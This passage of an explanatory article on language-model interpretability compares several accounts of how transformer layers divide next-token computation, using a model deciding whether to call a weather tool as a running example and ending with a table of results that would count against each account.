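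The researchers then trained 100 more models and added up the probability that each gave to all the words in the correct broad, middle and narrow categories. Throughout training, the total was highest for the broad category and lowest for the narrow one, but this order is guaranteed because the categories are nested. After 15,000 steps, the 40 words that one model ranked highest were the 40 members of the correct broad category, with words from the correct narrow category mixed in among the others. Nesting doesn't explain that mixture, so it is better evidence that the model had learned the broad category first.

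Li and colleagues measured both the order in which models learned parity and exact arrangements and the order in which the trained models computed them across layers. Parity-first models learned to give the right parity over the full 100 positions before they learned the exact arrangements, and after training they also computed parity in earlier layers. Pairwise models learned parity and arrangements together. The order of learning predicted the order across layers in this task, but the researchers had to probe and patch the trained models to establish this.

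## How other accounts divide the same computation

Early and late layers can do different work without the early layers making a coarse choice. Researchers have divided the forward pass in several other ways, mostly by the kind of work each group of layers does. Some of these accounts are compatible with commit-then-specify, while others predict a different result for the Tokyo request.

### Four stages of next-word prediction

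Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models predict the next word in four stages:

| Stage | Work | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
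| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens's ranking starts to favour a few tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower tokens' scores become common |

Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Changing the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, and swapping the last two ruined those of some. The middle layers were far more robust, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. They report that models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but that range can't include changes to the first layer.

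Lad and colleagues base the boundary between the second and third stages on two measurements. A probe was best at telling whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences when it read from around the middle of the network. At that depth, the logit lens still spread its probability over many next tokens. They infer that the model has the features but isn't yet using them to predict. But the model may already have been using them in a form the lens can't read.

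For the last two stages, they classified feed-forward neurons by their effect on the logits. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons become common about halfway through the network and peak at roughly 85% of its depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. In one test, probes on a group of prediction neurons could tell whether the next token ended in "-ing" better than probes on any single neuron. They use "ensemble" to mean many weak signals that add up to a prediction.

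For the Tokyo request, this account predicts that features such as "asks about weather" form by the middle layers. The call marker and the likely opening words of a plain reply then become more probable together, and the last layers lower the probability of the weaker candidates. The marker is one candidate among many, so the model needs no separate step to choose between calling and replying. A commitment to call could still form within the second or third stage, because the account doesn't specify the order in which features appear.

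The robustness of the middle layers seems to be evidence against any strict sequence, because if layer 14 makes the coarse choice and layer 15 uses it, reversing them should disrupt the model's predictions. But swapping neighbouring layers can't test a dependence that spans several layers, such as one between layers 14 and 22, because those layers stay in order. Lad and colleagues also used ordinary text, where few next words involve a choice like calling a tool. The predictions that did change could include most of those that need a sequence of steps. Repeating the deletions on tool-call prompts, and scoring the call and the tool's name separately, would be a fairer test.

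Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the stage boundaries are approximate, that a single layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may depart from the average pattern.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the computation by how much information moves between tokens. It describes early layers that mix information broadly, middle layers that mostly stop mixing and compress it, and late layers that refine the prediction. The middle phase begins when one token's hidden state acquires a few enormous values, called massive activations. Many attention heads then attend to that token instead of gathering information from the others. The phase ends when these values disappear.

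"Compression" sounds like the formation of a coarse summary, but it describes all the tokens' states together. Stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix, and let one row have length M while the others have a total squared length of R. The largest singular value σ₁, which measures how much of the matrix lies along its main direction, then satisfies

σ₁² / (sum of all squared singular values) ≥ M² / (M² + R)

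With one state of length 1,000 and 99 of length 10, the right-hand side is 0.99. The matrix looks almost one-dimensional, no matter how much the other 99 differ from each other. The last token of the weather prompt could therefore keep all its details about Tokyo and get_weather throughout the compressed phase.

On this account, the last token gets most of the information it needs from the request and the tool descriptions early on, and the late layers turn that information into a specific next token. The late phase could include looking up the letter of an answer option the model has already selected. The account doesn't require the model to decide to call a tool before it chooses which one.

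Compression also doesn't occur in every architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer, but no clear compression in models with gated attention, which can scale down what an attention block adds. If those models still commit to a tool call before choosing the tool, compression can't be causing the commitment.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested the account in four models that run the same group of layers several times before predicting a token. They measured mixing by how evenly each token spreads its attention. If token i gives a share α_ij of its attention to token j, its score is

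mixing = −(sum over j of α_ij log α_ij) / log i

The score is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when attention is spread equally across all available tokens. Blayney and colleagues average the score over every token except the first.

In three of the four looped models, the mixing pattern within each loop resembled that of a comparable model without loops. Ouro learned a pattern like that of the Llama models, although it was trained with loops from the start. A Llama model with loops added later kept the original stages, and its loop repeated the middle ones. Parcae's pattern matched that of a version trained to run its layers once. The fourth model, Huginn-0125, matched no known model without loops.

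The looped models did not consistently compress, so these results don't directly support the compression phase. Blayney and colleagues suspect that frequent rescaling of the residual stream prevents massive activations. They replaced "compression" with an "embedding" phase, which they identify by how well a probe can read the answer to a multiple-choice question. Probes did best in the middle of the loop, and the logit lens did best towards its end. This pattern could appear whether or not a network commits and then specifies.

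Ouro also shows why a fading lens reading is weak evidence that the model has reversed a decision. In its later loops, the lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls in the first few layers and recovers by the end of the loop. Blayney and colleagues think those layers convert the hidden state from a form suited to output back into a form suited to further computation. The choice may therefore still be present in a form that the lens decodes less accurately.

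Looped models would be useful for testing persistence. If a model settles on a tool call in its first loop, the layers that made the choice run again in the second loop with that choice already in the hidden state. A researcher could change the coarse choice between loops and see whether the next loop restores it.

### From meaning to answer to words

A model that can answer a question in English or Chinese may work out the answer in a form common to both languages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) proposes that early "conceptualization" layers extract the question's meaning, middle "reasoning" layers find the answer, and late "textualization" layers put it into words.

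One study compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, using logic and maths questions in five languages. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the same question in two languages, similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the end. For different questions in one language, similarity fell and then rose.

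These curves are good evidence that the middle layers depend less on the prompt's language. They are weaker evidence that those layers do the reasoning, because translations of a question share a topic and form as well as an answer. Comparing different questions with the same answer would help separate the effect of the answer from the effects of topic and form.

In the Tokyo example, the middle layers would arrive at something like "get the weather for Tokyo", and the last ones would turn this into the call marker. The account sets no order between the decision to call and the choice of tool, so commit-then-specify could describe what happens inside the reasoning stage. It also makes a separate prediction that would be easy to test. Because the marker is the same whatever language the user writes in, the model's internal states for translations of a prompt should stay similar up to the last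 layer if the translations lead to a call, but diverge if they lead to a plain reply.

Shao and colleagues further divide the reasoning layers into active and idle layers, the latter of which barely change the hidden state. In the idle group, which was layers 23 to 28 in one test, the hidden states of neighbouring layers are more than 95% similar. But an update at right angles to the hidden state can be almost a third as long as the state and still leave a similarity of 95%. A tool decision may depend on a single direction, so a layer that looks idle by this measure could still reverse the decision.

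### Details before the verdict

A model has to combine several details to solve a logic puzzle. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used true-or-false prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The answer is "True" because B is false.

They divided each prompt into three blocks: the facts, the expression and the query. At each layer, they replaced the activations for one block with an average and measured how much support for the correct answer fell. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the facts mattered mostly in the early layers, replacing the expression in the middle ones, and replacing the query in the late ones. The order was the same in three other models and when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

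The late position of the query is weak evidence because the query comes last in both prompt orders and the model answers from its final token, where late edits have the most direct effect. The order of the facts and the expression is better evidence because it stayed the same when the researchers reversed the two in the prompt.

On harder problems, the models kept using the facts in late layers. Chen and colleagues changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then restored that fact's original hidden state late in the network. Restoring it helped more on problems that needed an intermediate conclusion and on logical rules that the models found harder, with an average correlation of 0.449 between a rule's difficulty and the size of the effect. A verdict that still depends on the facts in late layers can't have become final much earlier. These results cover only the prompts where the model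 answered both the original and the altered version correctly, which made up 35% to 77% of all prompts, depending on the model and the prompt order.

If tool calls work the same way, the model first processes "weather", "Tokyo" and the tool descriptions, then compares them, and only then decides whether to call a tool. This conflicts with commit-then-specify if the comparison identifies get_weather before the model decides to call anything. Chen and colleagues' task can't test this, because "True" has no finer details for later layers to fill in.

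Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found a similar progression from small pieces to combinations. Bogdan trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, as it read short texts:

| What the classifier predicted | Example | Layers where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one item | Whether an apple is edible | 2–7 |
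| A relation between two items | Whether "church" and "organ" are related | 8–12 |
| An analogy among four items | Seed is to tree as egg is to chicken | 10–15 |

Information about single items and information about relations peak at clearly different layers, but the layers for relations and analogies overlap. The peak layer also depends on where the information is in the text. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and read the hidden state at the last word, all three kinds of information peaked deeper in the network. Similarly, a tool description thousands of tokens before the end of the prompt might become readable at a later layer than one near the end, regardless of the order in which the network makes its decisions.

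Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, did not follow a single progression. Relations and analogies were most readable at around layers 12 to 16, became much less readable, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that large models may run more than one hierarchy in parallel. The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream, so the dip between them need not mean that the stream lost the information. A single "best layer" can still be misleading, because a small change in the scores could move it from one peak to the other.

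In the weather example, "this request matches get_weather" is a relation between the request and one particular tool. Bogdan's ordering suggests that this relation forms after features of the individual words. The ordering doesn't establish whether the decision to call a tool comes before or after the match.

### Parallel pathways that combine at the end

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95. The last digit doesn't depend on the estimate, even though the estimate looks like a coarse answer and the last digit like a detail. If the estimate became readable first, that would be an example of order without dependence.

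An addition module in Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* splits the work into separate remainder calculations. For 6 + 8, it calculates that the sum leaves 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The first remainder is a binary property, whether the sum is even or odd. Some networks that track rearranged objects compute a binary property before the rest of the answer, but this module computes it alongside the other remainders. The module could use the first two remainders to find the third, since an even number that leaves 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4, but it calculates the third from the original numbers instead.

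The parts of a computation can form in the same layer. Quirke and Barez (2023) found in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that a one-layer transformer splits addition into parallel streams, one for each digit position.

If the pathways are parallel, some components in the tool-call example would determine whether the request needs a tool while others match it against the tool descriptions. Late layers would then combine "call" with "get_weather". Either group of components could finish first without the other using its output, so parallel pathways are compatible with order and persistence but not with dependence.

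The gate and router heads in Zou and colleagues' introspection tests may work in parallel. Parallel pathways would also help explain why language models tolerate the loss of a middle layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets training build several shallow sub-networks that contribute to the same output.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Neuroscientists often model simple decisions as the accumulation of noisy evidence. Someone who has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right gathers evidence for each direction, and chooses when the balance reaches a threshold. The residual stream looks similar because each layer adds to a running total. If m_l is the call marker's lead over the best opening for a plain reply at layer l, and e_l is what the next layer contributes, then, ignoring the final rescaling,

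m_(l+1) = m_l + e_l

Suppose the marker's lead is −1 at layer 10 and every later layer adds 0.25. The lead reaches 0 at layer 14 and 2 at layer 22. A researcher with a threshold of 0 would date the decision to layer 14, and one with a threshold of 2 would date it to layer 22, although every layer after layer 10 added the same amount.

A transformer also has no built-in threshold that ends the process. It runs all its layers whatever the total is, and the model picks a token only afterwards. A threshold would exist inside the network only if later layers stopped responding to contrary evidence once the lead was large enough. A researcher could test this by supplying the same contrary evidence to the final token at one layer after another. A sudden loss of effect at a certain lead, rather than at a certain layer, would support a threshold, because a loss at a fixed layer could just mean that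 too few layers remained to process the evidence.

Lad and colleagues describe the second half of the network as "gradually committing" to an output, because the uncertainty of the lens's predictions falls steadily there. But they averaged over many tokens, which can hide sudden jumps in individual ones. The sharp separation along Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector also looks more like a sudden jump than steady accumulation, at least in clear-cut cases.

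Accumulation of evidence towards a binary choice, such as whether to call a tool, fits commit-then-specify if later layers use the result to choose which tool. A race among all the possible outputs fits less well. If evidence accumulated separately for get_weather, get_stock_price and a plain reply, get_weather could win outright. The model would then call a tool because it had chosen get_weather, and "calling a tool" would only be a coarser description of that choice.

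### Commitment over written text

Zhang and colleagues measure commitment in a way that doesn't divide the forward pass at all. At each token of a response, they ask how probable it would be for the model to state each verdict immediately. They add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a verdict, pool the different wordings that count as the same answer, and subtract:

δ = log-probability of "yes" − log-probability of "no"

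When δ is 0, the two verdicts are equally likely. They set the margin for commitment at 2. At δ = 2, "yes" has 88% of the two verdicts' combined probability, but that combined probability may be tiny. If "yes" has a probability of 0.74% and "no" 0.10%, δ is about 2, although the model is almost certain to write something else next.

Qwen3-4B's responses followed a fixed template, and the lead varied with the question:

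| Question | Responses | Mean token where the verdict becomes readable | Mean lead, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a + b + c + d even? | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 |

Subtracting the lead from the verdict's position suggests that the model settles the even-or-odd question about 24 to 34 tokens into its response, but the comparison after only about 5. On the even-or-odd question, it has therefore written more than half of its response before its preference is stable, and it may be using what it wrote. A stable preference also doesn't show that the answer is right. On the comparison task, the model settled on a wrong answer in eight responses, on average 19 tokens before stating it.

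A probe for δ could succeed just by detecting the model's position in the template, since preferences tend to grow firmer as the verdict approaches. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder to divide a summary of the hidden states into two small sets of numbers. One set predicted δ better, and the other predicted position better. The difference collapsed when they shuffled the training labels. This makes it unlikely that the probe detects only position, though they don't claim to have completely separated δ from position.

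Two further results limit what can be concluded from the lead. With stricter templates that always produced a readable verdict, the lead was shorter but still positive. Steering could shift δ slightly, but rarely changed which verdict was ahead and did not reliably change the final answer.

δ comes from the output probabilities at the end of each pass, so the lead, like other timings over written text, is not evidence about the order of layers. Zhang and colleagues could read δ from hidden states best at around layers 20 to 22, but this shows where in a pass the current preference is most readable, both before and after the model commits. The same lead could occur under any of the accounts that divide the computation by layer.

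The method could still test a version of commit-then-specify for written text. While an assistant reasons about the Tokyo question, a researcher could repeatedly compare the probability of the call marker with that of a plain reply, then compare the probabilities of the tools' names after the marker. If the assistant consistently favored calling a tool while its preferred tool kept changing, the result would fit the account. Zhang and colleagues have tested only two-way answers and leave larger sets of answers to future work.

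### The accounts compared

The last column gives a result that would count against each account.

| Account | What comes first | Is the first step binary? | Can later steps reverse it? | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-then-specify | A coarse choice | Usually | No | The details form just as well after a lasting erasure of the coarse choice |
| Four stages | Words and names built from tokens | No | The account doesn't say, but candidate outputs can change until the end | Confident next-word predictions form before features of meaning |
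| Mixing, compression and refinement | Broad mixing between tokens | No | Yes, late layers undo the compression | Models predict equally well without a compressed phase |
| Meaning, reasoning and words | Meaning that doesn't depend on the language | No | Yes, late layers return to a particular language | Translations of a question don't converge in the middle layers |
| Facts, expression and query | Facts in the prompt | No, although each fact in the tests is true or false | Late layers can return to the facts | The order of facts and expression follows the prompt's layout |
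| Items before relations | Properties of single items | No | Readability can fall and recover | Relations are readable before the items they connect |
| Parallel pathways | No fixed order | Not necessarily | One part can change without the other | Erasing one part stops the other from forming |
| Accumulation to a threshold | A weak preference | In the two-option version | Yes, until it reaches the threshold | Individual runs jump at the same layer, however strong the evidence |
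| Commitment over written text | A stable preference between answers | Yes, in the tests so far | No, by definition, until the verdict is readable | The preference keeps switching until the verdict appears |
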